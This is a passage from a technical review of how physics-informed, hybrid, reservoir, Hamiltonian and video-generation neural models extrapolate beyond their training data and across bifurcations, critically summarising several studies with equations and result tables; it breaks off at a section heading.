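A hybrid model uses known equations for most of a system and a network for the rest. In *Neural Network Augmented Physics Models for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics*, De Groote, Kikken and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to a slider-crank, a machine in which a rotating crank pushes a slider back and forth. They knew the equations for the rigid parts but treated the combined force of a spring and friction on the slider as unknown. A network with 32 hidden units predicted this force from the slider's position and velocity. They fitted the network and three uncertain physical constants together, using only measurements of the crank's motion and the motor's torque.

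They had 20 recorded runs of 0.4 seconds each. In one test, they trained the model on the ten slower runs and predicted the fastest ones. The predictions were less accurate than when the training data included fast runs, but still followed the general motion.

This extrapolation is easier than it may sound because the slider can travel only 10 centimetres at any speed, so a slow run that completes a turn already covers every position at which the spring acts. The known equations supply the inertial forces, which grow with the square of the speed, so the network mainly has to predict friction at unfamiliar velocities. De Groote and colleagues found that the learned force was accurate only near the recorded states. They did not test an ordinary network on the same fast runs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the known equations helped.

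They also examined what the model had learned by splitting the unknown force between two networks, one for forces that depend only on position and one for everything else. The first network reproduced the measured spring force, and its output fell close to zero when they removed the spring from the machine and repeated the experiment. This is good evidence that the network had learned a real force within the recorded range. De Groote and colleagues warn that in more complicated systems, a flexible network can learn effects that the known equations should account for. Richter and Kilbertus address the same problem with their penalty on overlap.

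### Why a physics penalty works only where it is evaluated

One can also penalise a model for breaking a law instead of building the law into it. Yang and colleagues did this in their predator–prey experiments by penalising differences from the true vector field at states along the true and predicted training trajectories. They call the region of state space that these trajectories occupy a corridor, and the penalty has no direct effect on the network outside it.

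They therefore also trained on a wider range of starting populations, to enlarge the region where the penalty applied. Widening the range alone reduced the test error from 20.46 to 16.10, and adding the penalty reduced it only to 15.63, so the penalty helped little once the data were broader. The combined model was also trained on 128 starting states at a time instead of the baseline's 32, so its advantage over the baseline comes partly from more and better-placed data.

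The predator–prey equations have a conserved quantity, which is constant along each closed orbit. In the combined model's rollouts, this quantity was wrong by an average of 93%, compared with 108% for the plain neural ODE and 0.35% for the model with the true form of the equations. A 93% error is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' claim that their method recovers the closed orbits. Because the penalty used the true law, they could have evaluated the penalty at any populations. Doing so would amount to copying the law into the network, which is possible only when the law is already known.

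Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) usually have a different input. The network takes time, or position and time, and returns the solution itself. For a pendulum, it would return the angle $\hat\theta(t)$, and training would minimise

$$\sum_i\big(\ddot{\hat\theta}(t_i)+\sin\hat\theta(t_i)\big)^2$$

together with any error in the starting state. If all the times $t_i$ lie between 0 and 10, nothing in the loss requires the network to obey the equation at $t=12$. A tanh network eventually levels off, so the predicted pendulum would come to rest, usually at an angle where gravity should be pulling it down. The complete law was available during training, but the finished network doesn't use it to calculate the next state.

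Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) can fail to extrapolate even close to the training domain. In *On the Generalization of PINNs outside the training domain* (2023), a PINN generally could not extend the solution of a fairly simple one-dimensional problem into an area 25% larger than the one used for training. Most of the training settings the study varied affected either extrapolation or training time.

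Fesser and Qiu (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, found that PINNs extrapolated nearly as well as they interpolated for some partial differential equations, but not for others. High frequencies in the solution did not cause the failures. A form of transfer learning, in which a network starts from what it learned on another problem, reduced extrapolation errors by up to 82%. Miñoza's SPIKE, described earlier, is a newer attempt to solve the same problem.

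Fesser and Qiu also varied the size of the networks. Once a network could fit the solution almost perfectly inside the training domain, neither enlarging it nor adding more points inside the domain affected its extrapolation. If excess expressive power were the cause, the larger networks should have done worse. This result applies to continuing a single solution, which is a different task from learning a force law and applying it at new energies. A PINN is given the physical law and learns only the solution, so extrapolation can be poor even when the law is known.

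## Predicting behaviour at parameter values never seen

Hamilton's equations constrain a network at each value of a system's control parameter, but they don't determine how the energy function changes from one value to another. To predict the motion at a new value, a model has to extend the energy function to that value, and the motion there may be of a kind that never occurs in the training data.

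Suppose the pivot of a slightly damped pendulum spins about the vertical, and let $\mu$ be the square of the spinning rate. In the units used earlier, and leaving out the damping,

$$\ddot\theta=-\sin\theta+\mu\,\sin\theta\cos\theta .$$

Up to $\mu=1$, the pendulum comes to rest hanging straight down. Above that value, the downward position is unstable, and the pendulum settles at an angle of $\arccos(1/\mu)$, which is about 34 degrees at $\mu=1.2$. A change in the kind of long-term motion at a particular parameter value is called a bifurcation.

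Although the motion changes abruptly, the acceleration at any fixed angle is a straight-line function of $\mu$, so its value at $\mu=1.2$ is $-4$ times its value at 0.2 plus 5 times its value at 0.4. Recordings at those two settings are therefore enough to predict the bifurcation if the swings covered the new resting angle and the model extrapolates in a straight line in $\mu$. If both measured accelerations are off by up to $\delta$, the predicted acceleration can be off by up to $9\delta$.

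### Combining two trained models of the Lorenz system

Chen and Inubushi (2026), in *Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization*, used the same arithmetic on the Lorenz system, whose heating parameter is $\rho$. They trained one reservoir computer twice, at $\rho=23$ and $\rho=24$, on trajectories that all end at rest. The fixed random connections were the same both times, so the two models differ only in their output weights, $W_{23}$ and $W_{24}$. The combination

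$$W_\theta=(1-\theta)\,W_{23}+\theta\,W_{24}$$

should then describe the system at $\rho=23+\theta$. If the two sets of weights have errors of at most $\varepsilon_{23}$ and $\varepsilon_{24}$, the error of the combined output is at most

$$|1-\theta|\,\varepsilon_{23}+|\theta|\,\varepsilon_{24}+\tfrac12\,C\,|\theta(\theta-1)| ,$$

where $C$ measures how strongly the ideal output function curves as $\rho$ changes. For $\rho=28$ this is $4\varepsilon_{23}+5\varepsilon_{24}+10C$.

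The combined reservoir produced chaos at $\rho=25$ to 28. Chen and Inubushi compared its distribution of one variable with the true distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.00006 at $\rho=25$, about the same as between two simulations of the true equations, and 0.0015 at $\rho=28$.

The bound explains why this can work, but nobody can calculate it in advance. It assumes that an ideal output function exists at every $\rho$ and varies smoothly with $\rho$. It also requires the errors $\varepsilon$ to be small over a whole region of reservoir states, including states that never occurred in training.

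The location of the training values matters too. Above $\rho\approx13.9$, the Lorenz system can behave chaotically for a long time before it comes to rest, so even trajectories that end at rest can pass through many of the states occupied by the chaos at higher $\rho$. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* tests this with transformers trained on 512 short trajectories from different ranges of $\rho$. Models trained only below 1, or only between 1 and 13.9, never produced the repeated switching of Lorenz chaos in eight test runs at $\rho=28$ and 32. A model trained between 13.9 and 24.06 produced it in all eight. Only one model was trained per range, and the successful range was also the closest to the test values. Still, Norton and colleagues found a similar result for the Duffing oscillator, where a model reproduced an unseen attractor only if its training trajectories had passed through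 the surrounding states.

### Too many ways to depend on the parameter

Often the network does not receive the control parameter as an input. Trede, Doll, Weber and Durstewitz, in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, study models in which many systems share one network. Each system $j$ has its own number $l^{(j)}$, called a feature, which shifts the network's weights:

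$$\theta^{(j)}=\theta_c+l^{(j)}\,\theta_v .$$

Training jointly fits the shared weights $\theta_c$, the directions of change $\theta_v$ and the features. In earlier work, the learned features often tracked the true control parameter, but the models still failed at new kinds of motion.

The first cause that Trede and colleagues identify is close to the argument about expressive power. It concerns the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that tells how each variable's rate of change responds to each variable. The Jacobian's eigenvalues at a resting state determine whether small disturbances there die out. In the Lorenz system,

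$$\dot x=10(y-x),\qquad \dot y=x(\rho-z)-y,\qquad \dot z=xy-\tfrac83 z ,$$

$\rho$ appears in only one of the Jacobian's nine entries, but in the learned model the feature usually affects all of them. The true Jacobian has the form $J_0+pJ_1$, where $p$ is the control parameter. If the model has the correct $J_0$ and $J_1$ plus a spurious dependence $S$ in entries where $J_1$ is zero, the error in its Jacobian is $pS$, which grows in proportion to $p$. The Bauer–Fike theorem limits the resulting error in the eigenvalues to a constant times the size of $pS$.

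Linear error growth is much slower than the exponential bounds discussed earlier allow. If a model is correct at the midpoint of the range from $\rho=5$ to 22.5 and its slope in $\rho$ is slightly wrong, its error at $\rho=35$ is only 2.4 times its error at the edge of the data. But predicted bifurcations are sensitive to small errors. Near the point where the Lorenz resting states lose stability, the real part of the critical eigenvalues changes by only about 0.03 per unit of $\rho$, so an error of 0.1 in that real part moves the predicted bifurcation by more than 3 units of $\rho$.

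According to the proof, training leaves $S$ undetermined. This can be only partly true, because $S$ also changes the Jacobian inside the training range, where data can correct it. The claim is still plausible for the Lorenz experiment. Much of the recorded motion settles to rest, and the network has 12 internal variables for a three-variable system, so many of its slopes have little effect on how well it fits the recordings.

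The remedy is a penalty on the absolute values in $\theta_v$, which pushes most of them towards zero, together with a limit on the rank of $\theta_v$. (As printed, $\theta_v$ has one row per feature, so with a single feature its rank cannot exceed one anyway and the penalty must do the work.)

Trede and colleagues trained neural ODEs at 16 values of $\rho$ from 5 to 22.5, where the system always comes to rest, and tested them at values up to 35. They repeated the training ten times with and without the penalty. Both versions did about equally well inside the training range. Without the penalty, the models failed at the transition to chaos, while the penalised models followed the true behaviour far beyond it. The paper places this transition at both 24.06 and 24.74 in different passages. A chaotic attractor appears at about 24.06 alongside the two stable resting states, which lose their stability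 at about 24.74.

This is some of the best evidence that excess freedom harms extrapolation, because the two versions fitted about equally well and differed mainly in the restriction. However, the freedom at fault is specifically in how the law may change between parameter values. The penalty restricts only this and leaves $\theta_c$ alone, so at any single value the network can represent as many laws as before. The penalty also encodes the fact that a physical parameter usually acts through a few terms.

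### When one feature seems too rigid

The second cause is the opposite fault. A single feature changes both the position of a resting state and the Jacobian there, and Trede and colleagues argue that the model then can't get both right. Consider one variable in a region where the network is linear:

$$\dot z=(w_c+l\,w_v)\,z+h_c+l\,h_v .$$

The Jacobian is $w_c+l\,w_v$, and the resting state is

$$z^*=-\frac{h_c+l\,h_v}{w_c+l\,w_v}.$$

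With $w_c=w_v=-1$, $h_c=1$ and $h_v=3$, the resting state is $(1+3l)/(1+l)$. As $l$ grows, the Jacobian grows without limit but the resting state approaches 3. With tanh units, by the theorem, the resting state can move at most logarithmically. A real system need not obey either limit; the Lorenz resting states, for instance, keep moving outwards as $\rho$ increases.

Feature splitting, the proposed fix, gives each system two features. One changes only the weights that affect the Jacobian, and the other changes only constant terms, which shift the vector field without altering its slopes.

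The test used the Selkov oscillator, a model of a chemical reaction in living cells:

$$\dot x=-x+ay+x^2y,\qquad \dot y=b-ay-x^2y .$$

With $a=0.1$, the system oscillates when $b$ is between about 0.42 and 0.79 and comes to rest otherwise. Trede and colleagues trained models at 15 values of $b$ from 0.8 to 1.1, using short trajectories approaching rest, and tested them at values down to 0.3. Models with split features predicted both that oscillation would start as $b$ decreased and that it would stop at still lower values. Models with one feature did much worse, as did models with two features that could each change every weight.

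The study therefore finds both too much freedom and too little, but the finding of too little needs qualification because the theorem concerns a "generic" model at very large parameter values. In the one-variable example, setting $w_v=0$ and $w_c=-1$ gives $z^*=1+3l$, which grows without bound as $l$ increases. The Selkov parameter $b$ is such a case, since it enters only as a constant inflow. A one-feature network can reproduce that dependence exactly by changing only one output bias.

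Most of the systems considered have the form $\dot x=f_0(x)+p\,f_1(x)$, as do the Lorenz equations. If the feature changes only the outer weights of a network with one hidden layer, the network's output also has this form, and with enough units it can match $f_0$ and $f_1$ on any bounded region. One feature is therefore enough to represent the correct dynamics for these systems at moderate distances. Training did not find this solution, much as recurrent networks trained on one basin did not learn a correct model of two.

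Every one-feature model is also a split model, and every split model is also a two-feature model. The split models, the class of intermediate size, extrapolated best, so neither shrinking nor enlarging the class reliably improves extrapolation. Splitting provides a separate control for constant inflows such as $b$. On the Lorenz system, where $\rho$ multiplies a variable, models with splitting alone still diverged, and adding the sparsity penalty gave the lowest errors. On the Selkov system, the penalty gave no consistent improvement. Each remedy helped most where it matched how the parameter enters the equations.

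Trede and colleagues say their method needs no explicit knowledge of the control parameters, but this is true only of training. To predict a new setting, they fit a simple curve to the features as a function of the known parameter values and extend it. Without those values, a user could not choose the feature for the new setting.

### The effect of large time steps

A third problem affects only models that predict the next state, such as recurrent networks. Suppose a disturbance grows at a rate $j_0+pj_1$, which is linear in $p$. Over a time step it is multiplied by

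$$e^{a}=1+a+\tfrac12a^2+\dots,\qquad a=(j_0+pj_1)\,\Delta t ,$$

which is not linear in $p$. A model whose Jacobian is $\hat J_0+l\hat J_1$ can match $1+a$ but has no separate term for the square. Trede and colleagues therefore take the missing term as a measure of reliability and trust the model only where

$$\tfrac12\big\|(\hat J_0-I+l\hat J_1)^2\big\|\le\varepsilon .$$

For one variable with $\hat J_0-1=-0.1$, $\hat J_1=0.05$ and a tolerance of 0.02, the condition becomes $|-0.1+0.05\,l|\le\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$, so the feature $l$ can range from $-2$ to 6. At $l=6$ the model multiplies disturbances by 1.2 per step, while the true factor is $e^{0.2}\approx1.221$. Halving the time step halves both coefficients. If we also halve the tolerance per step to keep the error per unit of time the same, the range widens to about $-3.7$ to 7.7.

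This range is a rule of thumb that assumes the model has learned the linear part correctly, which is uncertain outside the data. According to the accompanying proof, training absorbs the constant and linear parts of the squared term, which leaves only $\tfrac12(0.05\,l)^2$ and would make the range $-4$ to 4. For several variables, the leftover term involves the matrix $J_1^2$. This matrix is zero for the Lorenz system, where the only nonzero entry of $J_1$ is off the diagonal, and for the Selkov system, where $J_1$ itself is zero, so the two experiments do not test this limit.

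### Two Hamiltonian networks that disagree about chaos

Choi (2026), in *Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos with random-feature Hamiltonian neural networks*, compared models with the same built-in physics. The main test system was the Hénon–Heiles system, a particle moving in a plane with energy

$$H=\tfrac12(p_x^2+p_y^2)+\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)+\mu\left(x^2y-\tfrac13y^3\right).$$

At a fixed energy of 0.13, most orbits are regular for small $\mu$, and chaos spreads as $\mu$ rises. Both kinds of network took the state and $\mu$ as input and returned an energy. They were trained on exact rates of change at $\mu=0.4$, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and tested at values up to $\mu=1.1$.

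One model was a conventional Hamiltonian network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained by gradient descent. The other, the random-feature network, had two layers of 2,000 units with fixed random weights. Its output was a weighted sum of the second layer's units, and a single penalised least-squares fit determined the 2,000 coefficients in that sum.

To measure chaos, Choi followed 28 orbits and recorded 50 points where each crossed a fixed slice of state space. A regular orbit traces curves on the slice, while a chaotic one scatters over an area and so visits more cells of a grid laid over the slice. At $\mu=1.1$ the true orbits visited 37.6 cells on average. The random-feature orbits visited 38.4, compared with 26.1 for the orbits of the conventional network and 25.0 for the orbits of an average of 20 such networks.

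Choi repeated the comparison on three other systems: a version of Hénon–Heiles that has a confining wall and depends on $\mu^2$, a system with a different, Barbanis-type coupling, and a pair of coupled molecular bonds (the Morse pair). The table gives the average finite-time Lyapunov exponent at the largest parameter value tested.

| System | Training values | Tested at | True | Random features | Conventional | Average of 20 | Best of nine conventional designs |
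|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hénon–Heiles | 0.4–0.7 | 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.053 |
| With a wall | 0.9–1.2 | 1.5 | 0.263 | 0.271 | 0.066 | 0.057 | 0.159 |
| Barbanis type | 0.8–1.2 | 1.6 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| Morse pair | 0.3–0.5 | 1.1 | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.103 |

The random-feature network came within about 8% of the true exponent in all four systems, while the conventional networks' predictions stayed too regular. Averaging 20 conventional networks did not help, so they share the error, and it does not come from random variation between training runs.

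However, Choi tuned the two kinds of network unequally. For each system, Choi ran 300 trials to tune the random-feature network's activation function, width, weight scales and penalty, and kept the setting that best predicted a held-out parameter value inside the training range. Choi fixed the conventional network's design beforehand. The last column shows the best result from a later test of nine combinations of width and activation function. Choosing the best result after the fact favours the conventional networks, but none reached the true value. Replacing tanh with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, at the same width roughly doubled the exponent in both Hénon–Heiles systems, so the original baseline was weak. Choi did not search over the conventional network's learning rate, weight penalty or scaling of $\mu$.

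The two models also differed in accuracy inside the training range. In the system with a wall, the random-feature network's slices were about 17 times closer to the true ones at the parameter values examined. Since extrapolation multiplies errors, part of the network's advantage may come from this better fit.

Choi tentatively suggests that the search favours models whose energy changes in a simple way with the parameter. The chosen settings support this. The search could scale the random weights on the parameter by any factor from 0.02 to 6, and it always selected one between 0.020 and 0.042. At that scale, raising $\mu$ from 0.7 to 1.1 shifts the input of a typical first-layer unit by only about 0.01, so the unit's response is almost linear in $\mu$. In the conventional network, the same change moves the scaled input from 0.33 to 1, far enough for the response of tanh units to curve. The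 true energy is exactly linear in the parameter in three of the systems and quadratic in the fourth, so a preference for simple dependence suited all four.

Network size doesn't explain the result. The search covered widths from 200 to 2,000 and selected 1,800 or 2,000 in every system. In three systems, widening the conventional tanh network from 200 to 2,000 units slightly reduced its error in the number of cells visited, though in the Morse pair it made orbits escape. When Choi refitted the last layer of the conventional networks by penalised least squares, only a minority of them recovered the transition.

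Supplying $\mu$ as an input also makes the task easier than it looks. Rescaling the coordinates turns a larger $\mu$ into a higher energy in the standard Hénon–Heiles system, so raising $\mu$ from 0.7 to 1.1 is equivalent to raising the energy from 0.064 to 0.157. A network without $\mu$ would have to predict forces more than one and a half times as far from the centre as any in its data, whereas a network given $\mu$ can extrapolate linearly in $\mu$ at mostly familiar states.

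### Reservoir computers that anticipate a collapse

Choi took the idea of tuning fixed random features from reservoir computing, which has the longest record of predicting across bifurcations. A parameter-aware reservoir receives the control parameter $p$ through an extra input:

$$r_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,r_t+\alpha\tanh\!\big(Wr_t+W_{\text{in}}x_t+W_p(p+p_0)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reservoir's state, $x$ is the measured state, the matrices hold the fixed random connections, $\alpha$ sets how fast the reservoir responds, and $p_0$ is a constant offset. After training, the user changes $p$ and feeds the reservoir's predictions back to it as input.

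Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, compared such reservoirs with transformers on systems that suddenly collapse when a parameter passes a critical value. In a food-chain model, for example, the predator dies out when the environment's capacity $K$ exceeds 0.99976. They trained each network at three safe parameter values (0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 for the food chain), then raised the parameter step by step until the motion the network generated collapsed.

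| System | True critical value | Reservoir's estimate | Reservoir runs that collapsed | Transformer's estimate | Transformer runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.99976 | 0.99986 | 100% | 1.150 | 38% |
| Power grid | 2.98983 | 2.98983 | 100% | 3.026 | 0.1% |
| Laser cavity (Ikeda map) | 1.0027 | 1.0073 | 100% | none | 0% |

The text's claim that the transformers never predicted a collapse contradicts the 38% in the table. The collapses they predicted came at parameter values that were far too high, so these predictions are of little practical use.

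The transformers had about five million trained weights and the reservoirs only a few thousand, but this is weak evidence that excess expressive power made the transformers fail, because Zhai and colleagues also varied the transformers' size without success. They tuned eight reservoir settings separately for each system, including the scale and offset of the parameter input, but used the same transformer settings for all three. In the power grid, the parameter's training values differ by only 0.00005, so using them would do little to reduce a transformer's training error.

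Zhai and colleagues propose that a reservoir succeeds because it is itself a dynamical system whose motion changes smoothly with $p$. Studies of trained reservoirs fit this account. Sisodia and Jalan (2024) found in *Dynamical analysis of a parameter-aware reservoir computer* that the reservoir itself bifurcates near the point where the real system does. *Dynamics of reservoir computing for crises prediction* (2025) traces successful predictions of sudden transitions to the trained reservoir's fixed points.

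These methods require knowing the parameter's value during training and at the new setting, and the training values usually lie close to the transition. Zhai and colleagues say that no method can predict exactly when the collapse will happen or what follows it, because the data contain nothing about the collapsed state. *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2024) extends the approach to jumps from one steady state to another. *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics* (2022) treats systems whose conditions drift with time. Trede and colleagues object that models of drifting systems tie the dynamics to time, so a user can't explore parameter values freely.

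The best method depends on the kind of motion. *Bifurcations from Weight Space* (2026) compared two models that take the parameter as input, JEPAWG and PHLieNet, at parameter values outside their training ranges. JEPAWG did better on cycles that kept changing with the parameter, while PHLieNet preserved a resting state of the Lorenz system that JEPAWG lost. In one chaotic system, PHLieNet tracked the true motion for longer, but only JEPAWG's rollouts always stayed bounded.

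### Transformers that do cross a bifurcation

Transformers can succeed at this task under other conditions. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* trained one with only 8,304 weights on the logistic map, $x_{n+1}=r\,x_n(1-x_n)$, for $r$ between 2 and 3, where $x$ always settles to one value. As $r$ rises above 3, $x$ in the true map cycles through 2 values, then 4, then 8, and eventually becomes chaotic. The transformer and an ordinary feed-forward network of about the same size both reproduced seven of these doublings.

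This transformer was trained on parameter values from the whole interval, not just three, and it worked best when it received only the current state. Its average error outside the training range rose from 0.028 to 0.130 when it also received up to 255 past states. A long history shows how the system is behaving, so the model may have less need to learn what the parameter does. The transformers of Zhai and colleagues take up to 512 past points as input.

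The period doublings came in the right order but at slightly wrong values of $r$. The seventh occurs at $r=3.570$ in the true map, at 3.510 in the transformer and at 3.586 in the feed-forward network. The ratio between successive gaps was almost exactly right (4.6687 compared with 4.6691), but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because all maps of this general type with a parabola-like peak approach the same ratio. A polynomial model that could represent the law exactly had a far smaller error of 0.0022, about the level of sampling noise.

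The same transformer failed on the family $1-\mu|x|^4$, whose peak is flatter than the logistic map's. Its bias towards parabola-like peaks, which suited the logistic map, led it to learn the wrong shape here. It reproduced only one period doubling, although the true family has at least six.

The study also varied network width in a Lorenz experiment with two changing parameters, training on settings where the motion comes to rest. With 8,192 training trajectories, a model with 525,824 weights had about a third of the validation error of one with 131,840. But its rollouts stayed finite at only 1,173 of the 2,304 parameter settings in the full grid, compared with 1,945 for the smaller model. With 2,048 trajectories, the larger model stayed finite at more settings than the smaller one, 2,225 compared with 2,155. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the large difference in the first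 comparison may not be typical.

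## Evidence from large pretrained models

Most of the networks discussed so far were small and learned from a single system. Large pretrained models have up to billions of weights and learn from far more examples, so their results show what happens when expressive power and data both grow. If excess expressive power were the main cause of poor extrapolation, larger models trained on the same data should extrapolate worse. More data should help mainly when it widens the training range, because that turns extrapolation into interpolation.

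### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

In the most direct test, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise, on videos of simulated balls. Each model received the first three frames of a video and generated the remaining 29. In the simplest task, one ball moved at constant speed. In the others, two balls collided or one ball fell along a parabola.

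The training videos had speeds from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5, in a world 10 units wide. The test videos had speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2, or both. Kang and colleagues varied the number of parameters from 22.5 million to 310 million and the number of training videos from 30,000 to 3 million. These are the average errors in speed for the constant-speed task:

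| Model | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 89.5 million parameters, 3 million videos | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| 310 million parameters, 3 million videos | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, fine-tuned on the task | 0.051 | 0.908 |
| True videos (measurement error only) | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Larger models and more data reduced the error inside the training range, from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model with the most. Outside the range, scale neither fixed the failure nor clearly worsened it. The 89.5-million-parameter model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its data grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million videos, and a model with 456 million parameters did no better. The 310-million-parameter model did slightly worse than the 89.5-million-parameter model, but the gap was smaller than the changes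 between data sizes for a single model.

Stable Video Diffusion was pretrained on a large collection of internet videos, but that didn't help it extrapolate here. The fine-tuned model's larger error at speeds outside the training range is hard to interpret, though, because it also fitted speeds within that range less well.

Constant speed is about the simplest law of motion, so the law's complexity doesn't explain the failure. A network given positions and speeds as numbers would only need to learn a linear function, which ReLU networks can extrapolate when the data cover enough directions. A video model has to infer the speed from shifted pixels and then draw the ball in the right places, and neither step is linear in the pixel values.

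Kang and colleagues argue that the models imitate the closest training example. They trained one model on balls with speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4. When the opening frames showed a ball at a speed between these ranges, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of them. When the gap was narrower, the model generated the middle speeds correctly. They trained another model on fast balls moving in both directions. When it was tested on slow balls, some reversed direction just after the opening frames. In another experiment, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square in all 1,400 tests of this kind.

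Imitation is only part of the explanation, at least for still images. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) compared image generators with a baseline that always returns the nearest training value. The generator beat this baseline at almost all circle radii outside the training range, but it extrapolated only a short way. Its accuracy for position was 97% between trained values, 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the trained region and 11% at 5.8 pixels.

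### New combinations of familiar objects

Scale helped when the test showed new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and hit each other. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations. They trained models on up to 60 of these and kept 10 for testing. Ten people judged whether each generated video obeyed the laws of physics.

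| Parameters | Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so the table does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Kang and colleagues attribute the gains to variety, which fits their finding that a hundredfold increase in data from a fixed range of speeds did not improve results at new speeds.

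With 60 combinations, the larger model produced fewer than half as many implausible videos as the smaller one, so its extra expressive power helped. However, the objects and most of their pairwise interactions were familiar, so the test involved new arrangements of known behaviour but no new speeds or forces.

### A video model that integrates motion

One remedy is to supply the step from speed to position, as second-order models do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, built a model called LDR that reduces each frame to a short list $s$ of the positions and extents of visual features. It measures their velocity $v$ and acceleration $a$ from the three opening frames, then advances them by

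$$a_{k+1}=a_k+f(v_k,s_k),\qquad v_{k+1}=v_k+a_k,\qquad s_{k+1}=s_k+v_k .$$

These steps are fixed except for $f$, a small learned network that predicts changes in acceleration. Training also adjusts the encoder, which extracts $s$ from each frame, and the decoder, which turns each predicted $s$ into an image by warping the last frame it was given.

The tests used the same ball simulator, with training speeds of 1 to 4 and test speeds of 0.05 to 6. The five tasks were motion at constant speed, parabolic motion, collision, bouncing, and motion while the ball grows or shrinks. The table gives average position errors for models that each learned one task.

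| Model | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard video diffusion model | 0.069 | 0.369 |
| LDR | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| LDR without the fixed integration steps | 0.104 | 0.273 |
| LDR with ordinary image features instead of positions | 0.062 | 0.151 |

LDR's small size does not by itself explain why it extrapolates better than the diffusion model. LDR has 4.1 million parameters and the diffusion model has 106 million, though most of those probably belong to the image compressor, since Kang and colleagues give 22.5 million for the same diffusion network. The version of LDR without the integration steps keeps the rest of the small model and still fails. It has to output the velocity itself, which grows beyond anything in training. The version with ordinary image features uses the same compressor as the diffusion model, yet its error outside the training range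 is less than half as large.

The integration steps produce much of LDR's prediction. When a ball moves at constant speed, follows a parabola or grows steadily, the acceleration never changes, so $f=0$ is correct at every speed. Collisions and bounces are a better test of what $f$ has learned, because the acceleration changes abruptly on impact. Outside the training range, LDR's error was 0.078 for collisions and 0.075 for bounces, compared with 0.191 and 0.243 for the diffusion model. Each figure comes from a single training run on very simple scenes.

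Li, Liu and colleagues also found that doubling the image resolution in each direction made the diffusion model worse outside the training range. For a model trained on all five tasks, error outside the range rose from 0.222 to 0.592, while error inside it hardly changed. They attribute this to a "capacity-driven regressor" that fits the training distribution too tightly. The experiment changed the image resolution but not the diffusion network's capacity, so it only weakly supports that explanation.

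### Pretrained video models and a swinging lamp

The newest video experiment is more favorable to large models. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six pretrained video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's motion and had to generate the lamp's. The loss measured only how well they reproduced the videos and contained no physical law. Before fine-tuning, none of the models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

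A pendulum's period grows with the size of its swing. If $T_n$ is the period of very small swings and $\theta_0$ is the largest angle in radians, then

$$T=T_n\left(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}+\cdots\right),$$

so a 60-degree swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10-degree one. A linear law gives no such difference. The nonlinear effects accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, so a model could almost ignore them and still fit well. Yet when Li, Wang and colleagues stopped the shaking and supplied two seconds of a true swing, five of the six models continued it with periods closer to those of the true pendulum than to those of a linear one.

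Given a single frame of the lamp held at 60 degrees, only the Wan model generated the correct swing, in three of four runs. The Hunyuan model left the lamp motionless in the air, although it continued the same swing correctly after seeing two seconds of it. It had learned how the period depends on amplitude but did not apply this to a single frame. One likely reason is that in every training video the lamp started at rest and moved only because the ceiling shook.

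The unshaken release is a new situation, though it may not involve a new angle. Pendulum length is a clearer case of extrapolation. Training lengths ran from 0.81 to 1.51 metres and test lengths from 0.70 to 1.76, so the most extreme test periods were about 7% shorter and 8% longer than any in training. The tests also included new earthquakes, buildings and hanging objects. Wan's average horizontal error across all unseen cases was 18.7 millimetres, less than one pixel, and its median error in every new condition was less than half the size of the swing.

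This is evidence that a very expressive network can learn a precise physical law from data. But the further training kept the original weights fixed and learned only small corrections to them, so it searched a much narrower set of functions than the whole network can represent. The extrapolation was also modest compared with going from 30 degrees to 170.

Other work suggests that video models can encode more physics than their output shows. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that simple readouts of the middle layers of video diffusion models could recover physical quantities and whether a scene was physically plausible, even when the generated videos broke the corresponding physical laws. The model may not use this information to generate the next frame, since a readout shows only that the information is present.

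### Hamiltonian video models

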